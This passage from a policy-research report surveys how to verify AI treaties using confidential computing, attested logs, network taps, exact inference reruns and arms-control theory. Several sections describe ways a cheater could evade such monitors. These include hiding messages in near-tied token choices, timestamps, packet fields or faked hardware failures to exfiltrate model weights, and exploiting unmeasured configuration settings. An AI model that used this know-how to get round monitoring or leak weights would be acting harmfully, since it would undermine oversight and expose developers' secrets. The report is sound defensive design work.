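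The verifier must also make sure that its data goes to the machine that produced the report. Otherwise an operator could forward a genuine report from one computer and collect the data on another. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The virtual machine creates a key pair at start-up and includes the public key in its report. The verifier then encrypts its data so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

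AI models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory that the processor doesn't control. Nvidia's H100 therefore has its own identity and signs its own report. As the confidential virtual machine starts, it requests the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, so anyone who taps the connection between the two chips can't read the data. The virtual machine can then attach the GPU's report to its own for the verifier to check.

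Large models need many GPUs at once, and sources disagree about whether confidential computing works across them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing an earlier study, reports that GPU confidential computing doesn't yet support jobs on several GPUs, which would restrict it to small verification tasks. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia advertises its Blackwell chips as supporting it across large clusters at close to normal speed, but none of the prototypes described below used more than one GPU.

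### One job through an attested log

Suppose the United States and China agree to run only models on an approved list, and an American company wants to serve one of those models from Texas. Engineers from both countries first read the program that will run the model, compile it and record the measurement it should produce.

The company starts the program in a TEE. The model weights are still encrypted, and the company's key server releases the decryption key only after checking the chip's report. As the weights load, the program hashes them and looks for the hash on the approved list. If the hash isn't on the list, the program stops.

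Users then send encrypted prompts, which the program decrypts and answers inside the TEE. At regular intervals, the program writes a log entry with the model's hash, the start and end times, and the amount of computing used. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly two operations per weight to produce one token, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so an entry covering a million tokens would show about 1.4 × 10^17. The program signs the entry with a key that exists only inside the TEE and adds it to a Merkle tree, whose root goes to the Chinese verifier.

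The verifier checks the chip's certificates, the measurement, the signature on the entry and the entry's place in the tree. If all four are valid, the verifier knows that the agreed program ran an approved model for the stated time, without having seen any prompts, answers or weights. The entry doesn't rule out other, unattested work on the same server. To enforce a ban on certain uses, the program could also run a classifier on each prompt and log the number flagged.

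Because the company stores the log, it could restore a copy from before an entry it wants to hide, or keep two logs and show the verifier only the harmless one. Shiina and colleagues built a system called CORDE to expose both kinds of cheating. The log runs in a separate TEE, which creates its own signing key and keeps track of the latest entry. The AI service can write only to the log with that key, and it tells users which key the log uses when they connect. If the records a user later retrieves are signed with a different key, they came from a different log.

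In tests on an H100, recording each message before an AI agent sent it to an outside service added 0.44% to task time. CORDE shows users the full text of every message that contains their data, whereas a treaty log would hide the contents. CORDE's method of tying a service to a single log would work for both kinds of log.

CORDE is designed for a less determined opponent than a treaty would face. It assumes that a provider won't tamper with records if users would see an error, but concedes that users may be unable to tell such an error from an ordinary crash. A government might accept some suspicion to hide a violation, so the parties would have to agree how many lost records count as a breach.

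Attested logs could also cover training. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that uses Intel processors and H100s to attest which dataset and settings went into a model. Because training programs read documents in random order from ordinary disks outside the TEE, the system uses a hash that does not depend on their order, so the report still identifies the complete dataset. Two states would need a common format to exchange such records, but *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no standard for shared audit logs has been widely adopted.

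Baker and colleagues rank on-chip security features as the most revealing of their six layers of verification, with potentially the smallest margin of error. An attested log records which program ran, while a verifier using a power meter or network tap must infer this from indirect evidence. Baker and colleagues also warn that technical problems remain unsolved and that states might have to replace older chips whose security is too weak.

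### The Oxford report's two approaches

Harack and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which an operator could keep all its work secret and still prove later exactly what its computers had done. No existing system achieves this, but they think a pair of data centres could come close.

The prover's own data centre runs the computation and issues cryptographic commitments to the code, the inputs and the results. The prover later encrypts the actual data and sends them to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Programs there confirm that the data match the commitments, test them against the treaty's rules and report whether they comply. The neutral centre then deletes the data. The verifier can keep its tests secret too.

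The report offers two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, in which the AI chips themselves attest to the code and data. The other uses network devices that hash the traffic between machines. Harack and colleagues think states could introduce confidential computing quickly on chips that already support it, while the network devices need more research. A data centre could also use both, so that a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated roots of trust.

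Besides the right chips, either approach would need inspectors to check the hardware in both data centres, and cameras and other sensors to monitor it for tampering afterwards. The prover would also have to let its most valuable data leave its building, although only in encrypted form.

In a summary of the report, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that confidential computing can already verify low-sensitivity work on a limited scale, using Nvidia's Hopper chips (which include the H100) and Blackwell chips. It expects that verifying extremely sensitive work will take a few years of intense effort and serious investment in data-centre security. On this view, today's chips might satisfy a regulator who wants to know which model a company serves, but not a general who must let a rival check a military system. Harack and colleagues add that a state with strong hacking skills might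 find flaws in confidential computing that let it steal the hidden data or falsify the results.

Their scheme has another gap that matters more as AI agents spread. A model that uses the internet while it works can send data out and bring new data in, and the neutral data centre may not be able to check all of it. A log like CORDE's could record what the model sent, but a person or program would still have to decide whether sending it broke the rules.

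### Working prototypes

Researchers have tested this approach mainly on safety evaluations, where the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to protect its questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE without a GPU. The program published each score in a public log with an attestation tying the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A user could later check that a chatbot was running the same model that was tested.

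The system produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The TEE caused very little of the slowdown, since the same processor cores produced 2.04 tokens a second without it. The paper reports a cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor with no TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times.

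Trask and colleagues have since tested a commercial model on such a GPU. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, had tried an early version of the setup in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but that trial used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so it protected nothing valuable. In the 2026 pilot, Google loaded the secret weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite onto a machine with one H100. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, and the research institute AVERI supplied private safety questions, and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another set about content harmful in Singapore. The evaluators received summary scores, and Google never saw the questions.

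The pilot resembles treaty verification in that Google owned both the model and the data centre, so the evaluators had to trust the chips to keep their questions hidden from Google. But Google had good commercial reasons to make the pilot succeed and little to gain from attacking its own hardware to read some benchmark questions. A government hiding a forbidden model would have a much stronger motive to attack.

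Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21% longer with Mistral-7B and 27 to 30% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B. An operator would have to test its own models before promising low overhead. Even 30% is small, though, compared with the overhead of proving a whole computation in zero knowledge.

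### What a valid report can miss

A chip can sign an accurate report about software that breaks the rules, without anyone cracking any encryption. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely cause. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it heavily emphasised gaps in measurement as a source of vulnerabilities.

A measurement might cover a program but leave out the settings that the server passes to it. Gloria Z gives feature flags, environment variables and start-up instructions as examples. The operator could use one of these settings to turn off the log, or to turn on a debugging mode that saves every prompt to disk. The program file would be unchanged, so its hash would still match and the signature would still be valid.

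Engineers can answer this by measuring the settings too. Tinfoil includes a fingerprint of its configuration file in the measured start-up command, and a small program, which runs first, enforces the file's settings. The WhatsApp audit also suggests that outside reviewers can find such gaps. They would have to keep looking, since each new version of the software may add a setting that nobody thought to measure.

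The model's hash can have a similar flaw. A hash that ignores order is useful for a training dataset, as in *PAL*M*, but a developer might propose one for the model's weights to conceal the model's design. Two models with the same weights in a different order would then have the same hash, and a prover could swap one for the other.

Software can also change after the chip has measured it. An attacker who finds a flaw in the operating system might replace a file while the machine is running, without changing the start-up measurement. Designers reduce this risk by removing whatever the machine doesn't need, such as remote login, command shells and tools for installing software. The verifier can also refuse reports from machines with outdated firmware. According to Trask and colleagues, a machine can't misstate its firmware version, because the key that signs the report depends on that version.

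People read source code, but the chip measures the compiled program. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, so a reviewer may not be able to confirm that the measured program came from the published code. A reproducible build fixes the version of every tool and component, so anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

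Few programs meet that standard today. Many developers instead use a trusted service such as GitHub Actions to compile the code and sign the result. China is unlikely to accept this for an American program, since Microsoft owns GitHub. The chip's lowest-level firmware is a harder problem, because its makers keep the code secret, so nobody else can rebuild it.

Even a perfect measurement only identifies the code and doesn't show that it obeys the treaty. To check that, the verifier has to read the code, much of which AI companies regard as secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its program. The TEE then ensures that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The researchers reason that a model's secrets lie in how it combines ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that the operations are public.

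This protects an evaluator that mainly fears hidden code will leak its questions. A treaty verifier would also want to know that the hidden code isn't training a forbidden model, and training uses the same ordinary arithmetic. Gloria Z leaves open whether anyone can judge a program's compliance from a partial view. Baker and colleagues list a version of this problem, checking what a job does when the prover may have disguised its code, as an open research challenge.

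### TEEs compared with zero-knowledge proofs

Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues compare the two technologies directly in *Confidential Computing Proofs*. They work for Microsoft, which sells confidential computing, but they describe where it is the weaker choice.

| | TEE attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for the prover | Under 10% | Several orders of magnitude |
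| Size of the evidence | About 640 bytes (AMD) or 2,355 bytes (Intel SGX) | From 64 bytes for simple statements to about 9 kilobytes for large ones |
| Time to check it | 13 to 27 milliseconds on a laptop | From under 1 to about 100 milliseconds |
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip's design, manufacture and keys, plus the software in the TEE | The mathematics, plus the software that turns a computation into equations |
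| If a chip makes an undetected error | The chip may sign a false result | The proof fails the check |

TEEs are faster than zero-knowledge proofs because they run the program itself and sign a short statement about it. At the highest overhead in the H100 benchmark, an hour of inference would take about 78 minutes in a TEE. At the speeds Xia and colleagues measured for zero-knowledge proofs, proving the same hour of work would take 10 to 14 days. Sampling, as in the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, narrows this difference, but it gives the verifier direct evidence only about the parts it sampled, whereas an attested program can record every job it runs.

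A zero-knowledge proof shows that a result follows from committed data by agreed rules, whichever computer did the work, while an attestation shows that particular software started on a genuine chip and then had the chip sign a particular message. Russinovich and colleagues explain that an attestation amounts to a proof of the result only if the software checks the claim correctly and the hardware is trustworthy. But a TEE can run ordinary programs that respond to users and keep records over time, which designers of zero-knowledge proofs have to rewrite as fixed calculations.

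TEEs have a clear advantage when both sides have secrets to protect. Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof has to hold all of the private data behind it. For a safety test with secret questions, this means either the developer would have to see the questions or the evaluator would have to hold the model's weights. With a TEE, neither has to see the other's data.

Zero-knowledge proofs protect secrets better than TEEs if something goes wrong. The proof reveals nothing about the hidden data, even to a verifier with unlimited computing power. A TEE holds the weights in readable form inside the chip, so someone who defeats the hardware may be able to copy them. Developers can also repair a proof system with a software update, whereas a TEE might need new certificates or new chips.

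Russinovich and colleagues accept that some users won't trust the hardware, and rival governments are likely to be among them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can rely on the result from a maker it trusts. This would make it harder to pass off a false result but would also put the weights at greater risk, because an attacker could steal them by breaking any one of the TEEs.

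## The case for verification without jointly trusted chips

Running one audit on TEEs from several makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, still puts each side's secrets inside chips that a rival may have designed. Cankaya thinks it is nearly impossible for rival powers to trust the same complex chip, and he wants researchers to put much less effort into building one. In his design, each government relies only on its own devices and compares their outputs with the other side's. If an American and a Chinese computer run the same calculation on the same data and get the same answer, each government can accept that answer because its own computer produced it. If a back door in either machine changed the answer, the two outputs would differ.

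The design also separates collecting evidence from judging it. Network taps on the data centre's cables have to keep up with the traffic, so they only copy and hash it. Judging the evidence takes complicated software but covers only a small random sample, so it can be done later and more slowly. It happens in the auditing environment, an isolated set of computers at the prover's site. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, whereas the scheme of Harack and colleagues sends it to a neutral data centre.

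### One request from prompt to verdict

Suppose a company in Guizhou serves an approved model, and the United States is the verifier. The company keeps its AI chips in groups of a few hundred. Guards, sensors and shielding cut each group off from the outside, except for a cable with a tap on it. A user asks for a translation, and the model answers with 120 tokens, each in its own data packet. Another user then receives an answer of 70 tokens.

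The tap consists of fixed circuits, ideally without any software, and produces one hash for every 150 packets, regardless of where one answer ends and the next begins. In this example from Cankaya and colleagues, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash begins with the second answer's remaining 40 tokens.

The tap sends each hash as pulses of light through a glass fibre that splits in two, so both governments receive it at almost the same moment. Each government adds its own timestamp, because a timestamp from the tap could hide a message in its last digits. The company has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hash and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The company also stores the plaintext and a private record of which answers belong to which hash and how the model produced them.

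Storing all of a data centre's outgoing traffic is affordable because text takes up little space. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of this traffic would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of the stored data would be formatting, about 200 bytes around each token, and the company could avoid storing much of it.

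Months later, the American verifier picks the first hash at random and sends its choice into the auditing environment over a one-way link. The company supplies both prompts, both answers and the matching records to at least three computers, which use different hardware and software. The company's government trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts a third. Each computer reassembles the packets and checks that they produce the hash from the tap. It then runs the model again to see whether the prompts lead to the recorded answers, and checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answers were part of a banned use.

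If the three computers agree, the verdict leaves the room over another fibre that both sides monitor. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and the disagreement is investigated. The message can be as short as the hash that the verifier asked about when nothing is wrong, and can identify the hashes of the suspicious data when something is. A company fails the check if it can't produce plaintext that matches the hash. A rerun that gives a different answer also leads to an investigation.

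This last rule protects the prover from a false or revealing verdict, but it also gives each side a veto. A guilty prover could program its computer to output a different result whenever the verdict is unfavourable, so the verifier would see a dispute instead of a violation. The third party's computer would help investigators identify which machine's output differed from the others, but that would settle the dispute only if the governments accepted the findings.

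Any program can look up a model on a list, but some verdicts, such as whether a text was part of a fraud, require judgement. Cankaya expects language models to do much of the reading for such verdicts. He cites Agentic Witnessing, a system in which a model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The prover might plant text in its records to mislead the model, but the verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate what future programs might detect.

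### What both sides have to inspect

The parts that both governments must examine do no computing. A simple fibre splitter is two glass fibres fused together so light entering one continues into both. It has no circuits that could contain a back door, and an inspector can check the glass under a microscope. If the inspectors need to cut a splitter open, the operator can swap in a spare while they take the original to a laboratory.

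One-way links are almost as simple. The sender has a laser but no light detector, and the receiver has a detector but no laser. The prover can attach splitters to the link and watch for light travelling backwards.

A compromised tap could send correct hashes and still hide a second message in the colour or timing of its light. To remove any such message, the prover puts its own relay on the line, which converts the light to an electrical signal and then emits new light on the prover's schedule. The verifier has no reason to trust this relay, so a splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device for comparison, and neither side has to open the other's equipment.

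Cankaya and colleagues handle random numbers in a similar way. Network software fills some fields in each packet, such as port numbers, with arbitrary values, and the prover could use these to smuggle messages out. Their gateway overwrites the fields with random numbers. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side first commits to a number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit:

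r = a ⊕ b

The result has a 1 wherever a and b differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each must commit to its number before seeing the other's.

Both sides also have to inspect the enclosures that stop data from bypassing the taps. This is much more work than checking glass, because it covers the walls, power lines and every cable that leaves the monitored area.

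### Using a fast chip without trusting it

A chip simple enough for a government to check completely is too slow to rerun a large model. In Cankaya's design, each party therefore uses both a simple device that it trusts and a fast commercial chip that it doesn't. The simple device assigns the work and compares the results, while the fast chip does the arithmetic.

The method works because the simple device withholds the expected answer from the fast chip. Suppose the prover claims that an approved model produced a certain text, and supplies records of some of the model's intermediate results. The simple device gives the fast chip the approved weights and the text, but not the recorded results. It then checks whether the results the fast chip returns match the recorded ones. If the claim was false, a chip with a back door could hide this only by returning the prover's false numbers, which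 it never received.

Even if the answer is withheld, the chip's maker and the prover could cheat by agreeing in advance on a rule for producing false numbers from the text. The other parties' computers would probably stop them if their fast chips came from different suppliers. This is why Cankaya wants the computers in the auditing environment to have as little hardware and code in common as possible.

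### Why a rerun has to match exactly

Comparing outputs works only if computers that haven't been tampered with get the same result. But the order of additions affects rounding, so the computers in the auditing environment may get slightly different results even when nobody has cheated. Accepting small differences would prevent these false alarms, but it would let a cheater hide information in those differences.

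A language model usually chooses each token by a weighted random draw. If the prover recorded the random seed, the verifier can repeat the draw. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the outcome. A dishonest operator could encode a message by deliberately choosing between nearly tied tokens, then blame the differences on rounding.

Rinberg and colleagues studied how someone could steal a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues report that their rerun test on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, slowed such a leak at least 200-fold. A token could carry about 17 bits without the test and about 0.1 bits with it. At the lower rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could still leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst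 case assumes that the data centre is fully busy and that the cheater controls every answer.

DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, also allows for small differences. As Cankaya describes it, DiFR processes a finished text in one pass instead of generating it again token by token. It can detect whether the operator secretly used a more coarsely rounded copy of the model, or made any other change that affects the numbers at least as much. Statistical tests like these can reduce the amount of information sent through a hidden channel, but they can't eliminate the channel.

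### Evidence that exact reruns are possible

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most inference is already repeatable if the operator records the right details. He ran two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs, with the settings that force repeatability turned off. Most of his prompts were about 10,000 tokens long.

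The results were identical to the last bit whenever the runs used the same chip model, software versions, number format for the weights, division of the model between chips, and batch size. This was true even of separate cards of the same type at two cloud companies. Several mixture-of-experts models also gave identical results with texts of about 120,000 tokens.

Batch size, the number of requests that a chip processes together, affects rounding because the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The content of the other requests in the batch never made a difference. Batch size is the only one of the five that changes while a model is in service, so the prover needs to log only one extra whole number for each pass through the model.

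The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to small whole numbers. Cankaya traced the problem to routines that add numbers in an order that varies by chance. One compressed model, Qwen3 8B, gave varying results with such a routine but identical results with a different kind.

He also reproduced GPU results on ordinary processors, using a program that rounds numbers exactly as the chip and its software do. In the feed-forward part of a layer of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the program matched every number from four types of Nvidia chip. In the attention part, 71 million intermediate numbers all matched for a text of 4,000 tokens. A verifier could therefore check a rival's computations without owning the same chips.

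This kind of imitation is slow, but sampling keeps the workload small. Rerunning 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three server processors could do this in a day without any slowdown. Cankaya expects imitation to make the work at least ten times slower, and a tenfold slowdown would raise the number to about 30. His most demanding case, 32,000 texts of 100,000 tokens, would need about 2,750 processors with the same slowdown. Both numbers are small compared with a data centre that has 200,000 GPUs.

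Exact matching can also expose undeclared changes, since different software often produces different rounding errors. Switching between two older versions of Nvidia's software changed some intermediate results by 1 to 5%. Exact matching is less reliable for detecting changes in batch size. Batches of four and five requests sometimes gave the same result, and batch size stopped affecting results when the chip was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. A prover could therefore secretly add some requests to a batch without changing the recorded answers, unless the agreement required software that makes batch size detectable.

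These tests covered only inference on Nvidia chips. Cankaya expects AMD's chips to work the same way because other researchers have already profiled their arithmetic, but an agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese chips. His program doesn't yet imitate mixture-of-experts models. Training is even harder because its backward pass often needs the forced ordering that slowed training in the test by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

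### Deterring a state that has to stay hidden

The design doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya takes his model of a cheater from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who describe an opponent that breaks the rules only if it can probably avoid being caught. Cheating doesn't pay when

p × C > G

Here p is the chance of detection, C is the loss from getting caught, and G is the expected gain from cheating. If C is five times G, any detection chance above 20% would deter a state.

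The longer a state secretly violates an agreement, the more likely it also is to be exposed, since one slip can be enough. Suppose a forbidden workload has a 5% chance of leaving a visible trace on any given day. Over 60 days, the chance that it leaves at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

That calculation treats each day as a separate gamble, but a careful state would first try to improve its odds. Cankaya points out that it could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably. The attack would have to defeat every layer of monitoring at once. The state would have to make the verifier's tap produce false hashes that still passed a check months later, because if it simply switched the tap off, the verifier would notice the missing hashes.

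Deterrence also depends on the stakes. If G is larger than C, even certain detection won't stop a state from cheating. A government that expected a secret lead in AI to be decisive might believe that G is larger than C, and taking more samples wouldn't change its mind.

### Telling cheating from malfunction

The consequences of getting caught also depend on whether other states believe that cheating took place. They are milder if the cheater can blame a failed check on a flipped bit or faulty software. But if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

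If reruns are exact, a party can't blame a mismatch on rounding. Hardware faults are harder to rule out. The parties can repeat a check to see whether an auditing computer made an error, but they can't reproduce a random fault in the original run.

Interrupted answers are just as ambiguous. Cankaya and colleagues use the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3 to estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A prover could fake some of these and hide about 13 bits in each by choosing the token at which an answer breaks off, for a total of roughly 1,000 bits a day. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take millions of years at that rate, but a short result could take only a day. The verifier can look for unusually high failure rates, though a prover who cheats while staying near the normal rate would be hard to spot.

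Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and that they agree on how many faults to tolerate. Above that number, they would start an investigation that demands more disclosure at each step. He doesn't specify the steps, which he regards as partly a political question. A prover who accepts routine checks might still refuse to disclose more.

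### Where the taps would go

A data centre has several networks, and tapping them differs in cost and difficulty. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of each option as a share of the price of the data centre:

| Network | What it carries | Cost of taps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers and commands | Under 0.01% | Messages hidden in permitted traffic |
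| Links to storage | Model weights and training data | 0.3 to 0.5% | Short bursts at very high speed |
| Links between AI chips | Intermediate results | 0.2 to 1.5% | Too much data to record in full, and many copper cables |

Links to the outside world are the cheapest to tap because they carry the least data. A group of 256 H100s produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, that is about 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap 10-gigabit network card can handle. At the same rate, 200,000 GPUs would produce about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times larger, the parts needed to tap it would cost about $885,000, compared with an estimated $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

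These taps can detect a forbidden workload only when its instructions come in or its results go out. To observe the workload while it runs, the verifier needs taps between the chips. A splitter there would divert 5 or 10% of the light, and many fibre links have little light to spare. Data from Meta's data centres suggest that even a small loss would make the weakest links fail more often.

Splitters don't work on copper cables, and manufacturers are connecting ever larger groups of chips with copper. Tapping copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal chips, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production could start. Google can link more than 9,000 chips in one group, so an entire frontier training run could fit inside a group without sending data through a tap placed between groups.

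Taps can also conflict with confidential computing. If a TEE encrypts the traffic and hides the keys from the operator, the prover can't decrypt it later for the auditing environment. Nvidia plans to extend this encryption to more of its links. Harack and colleagues' proposal to use both methods in one data centre would then work only if the tapped links stayed unencrypted or someone found a safe way to recover the keys.

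### The authors' aims and the hardware so far

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He wants states to be able to deploy it within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. The estimates for taps and storage meet the cost target, but they don't include the auditing environment, the shielding or the guards.

Similar devices already exist for other purposes. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices with programmable chips to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, a device that removes hidden messages from traffic on 100-gigabit links. TrustGuard, a research prototype, holds back a processor's output until a much simpler chip has rechecked the work. Aircraft use several computers that compare results, mainly to guard against faults rather than attacks.

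The treaty versions are much less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway, in Python, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Purpose-built circuits would be far faster. NetWarden reached full speed on a programmable switch, but its designers assumed that one party would trust the device. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built such a device with fixed circuits.

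Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has compared the available tap technologies. It is now studying whether splitters work under realistic conditions at 53 to 112 billion light signals a second. It has also run first experiments on wiping a computer's memory in a way that a verifier can check. Cankaya describes this optional addition to the design as early-stage work.

The auditing environment has not been built. It also poses the greatest risk to the prover, because the verifier's programmable computers would handle the prover's weights, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. He thinks the computers could fit into as few as three server racks, which would be easier to guard than a whole data centre. But he has not settled on how to securely install them, power them or feed them data.

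The timetable looks harder to meet than the budget. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. But the design requires each government to have its own trusted chips, and Cankaya considers a chip trustworthy only if the government relying on it had it made and assembled domestically. He acknowledges that even one government would need years and expensive infrastructure to secure the supply of the signal processors inside optical receivers. Installing finished equipment may take only a few months, but the states would first have to secure those chips, build the devices and let specialists try to break them.

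## The case that secrecy objections would survive the technology

A leading AI state might refuse to let a rival use one of these systems even if nobody could break it. Some sceptics doubt that governments would ever trust the equipment, and others think secrecy is often an excuse that better equipment can't remove. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) make a more general argument that applies even to states that sincerely want a deal.

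### Too little transparency or too much

An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves the balance of power unchanged, so both would gain by agreeing to keep that balance at a lower cost. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation for the lack of such agreements, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could end that fear by letting its rival look everywhere. States rarely offer this because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see things that could help their own government in a war.

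In their mathematical model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. If the first state cheats, monitoring has a probability τ of revealing it in any given period. A deal can hold only if

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

Below τ_min, the arming state gains by cheating because it will probably succeed before anyone notices. τ_min is higher for weapons that a state could build quickly or that would greatly shift the balance of power. Above τ_max, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or outarm its rival than keep the deal. If τ_min is greater than τ_max, no level of monitoring can sustain the deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

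The best theoretical argument for cryptographic verification comes from the same model. In it, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether the other side is cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. But the model treats arming purely as a cost, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that it leaves out agreements that also restrict valuable civilian activity, as a cap on AI training would.

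They test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because it didn't want other countries to find out that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A state that lags in AI might refuse for a similar reason, since inspectors would see how far behind it was.

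The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows that the conflict between transparency and security arose in some very large arms races, not that it caused 40% of all arming.

AI is harder to limit than warships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that a verifier has to monitor a technology more closely when its military and civilian uses look alike. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to AI. A large training cluster is easy to see, but its chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the army. A monitor checking only the size of one training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power.

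### When a less revealing tool would help

A simple scale shows what a better tool could change. Suppose the verifier won't sign an agreement without 80 points of assurance, and the prover won't accept more than 40 points of exposure. The prover's exposure is

E = F + r × A

A is the assurance the verifier gets, and r is the exposure per point of assurance. F is the exposure from allowing any monitoring at all, such as from having a rival's device in the building. The numbers below are invented.

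| Kind of monitoring | F | r | Exposure at 80 points of assurance | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with free access | 0 | 1 | 80 | No |
| A slightly less revealing tool | 0 | 0.6 | 48 | No |
| A much less revealing tool | 0 | 0.4 | 32 | Yes |
| The same tool, when the prover fears the equipment itself | 20 | 0.4 | 52 | No |

The much less revealing tool would let the two sides agree on any level of assurance from 80 to 100. Negotiators did something similar before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They gave up "anytime anywhere" inspections for more limited ones, including one that used a factory sensor to recognize banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

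A tool that reveals very little still fails if it can't reach 80 points, perhaps because it can't detect undeclared chips. No tool can help when the fact the verifier needs is itself the secret. This may be one reason Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort.

The prover also has to think about what its rival could learn later. Daley warns that future AI systems may extract more from stored monitoring records than anyone can today, especially when the records are combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. If better analysis raised r from 0.4 to 0.6, the prover's loss from the agreement would rise from 32 points at signing to 48. A prover that expects this will release less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Opponents can then use that uncertainty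 to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the prover even more fearful.

Daley proposes limiting how long the verifier may keep data, testing how much repeated queries reveal, and letting the prover audit what the verifier collected. Systems that release only a verdict would also help, since they leave little to analyse later. But he admits that research on minimal disclosure has covered only six narrow tasks, and that nobody has shown minimal disclosure would withstand a hostile state.

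### Officials have to rely on experts

Neither the American nor the Chinese president can check a zero-knowledge proof, so each would have to ask experts, many of whom work for agencies whose job is to protect secrets. Advisers will get into serious trouble if they approve a device that later leaks, but probably not if they advise against a treaty.

The experts, in turn, need to see that a device collects only what both sides agreed. Vaynman calls this "demonstrable control" in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). A host can decide where a human inspector goes, but not where she looks or what she remembers. A fixed camera gives the host more control, because the two sides can agree on its position and resolution.

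New verification technology can add to secrecy concerns, since the country that supplies it may have to reveal its own secrets to show how it works. Vaynman therefore thinks that familiar and even outdated tools can be easier to accept, and that using AI in on-site monitoring could make agreements less likely. This is a problem for Cankaya's plan to have language models read sampled records, although his auditing environment would release only a short verdict, regardless of what the models noticed.

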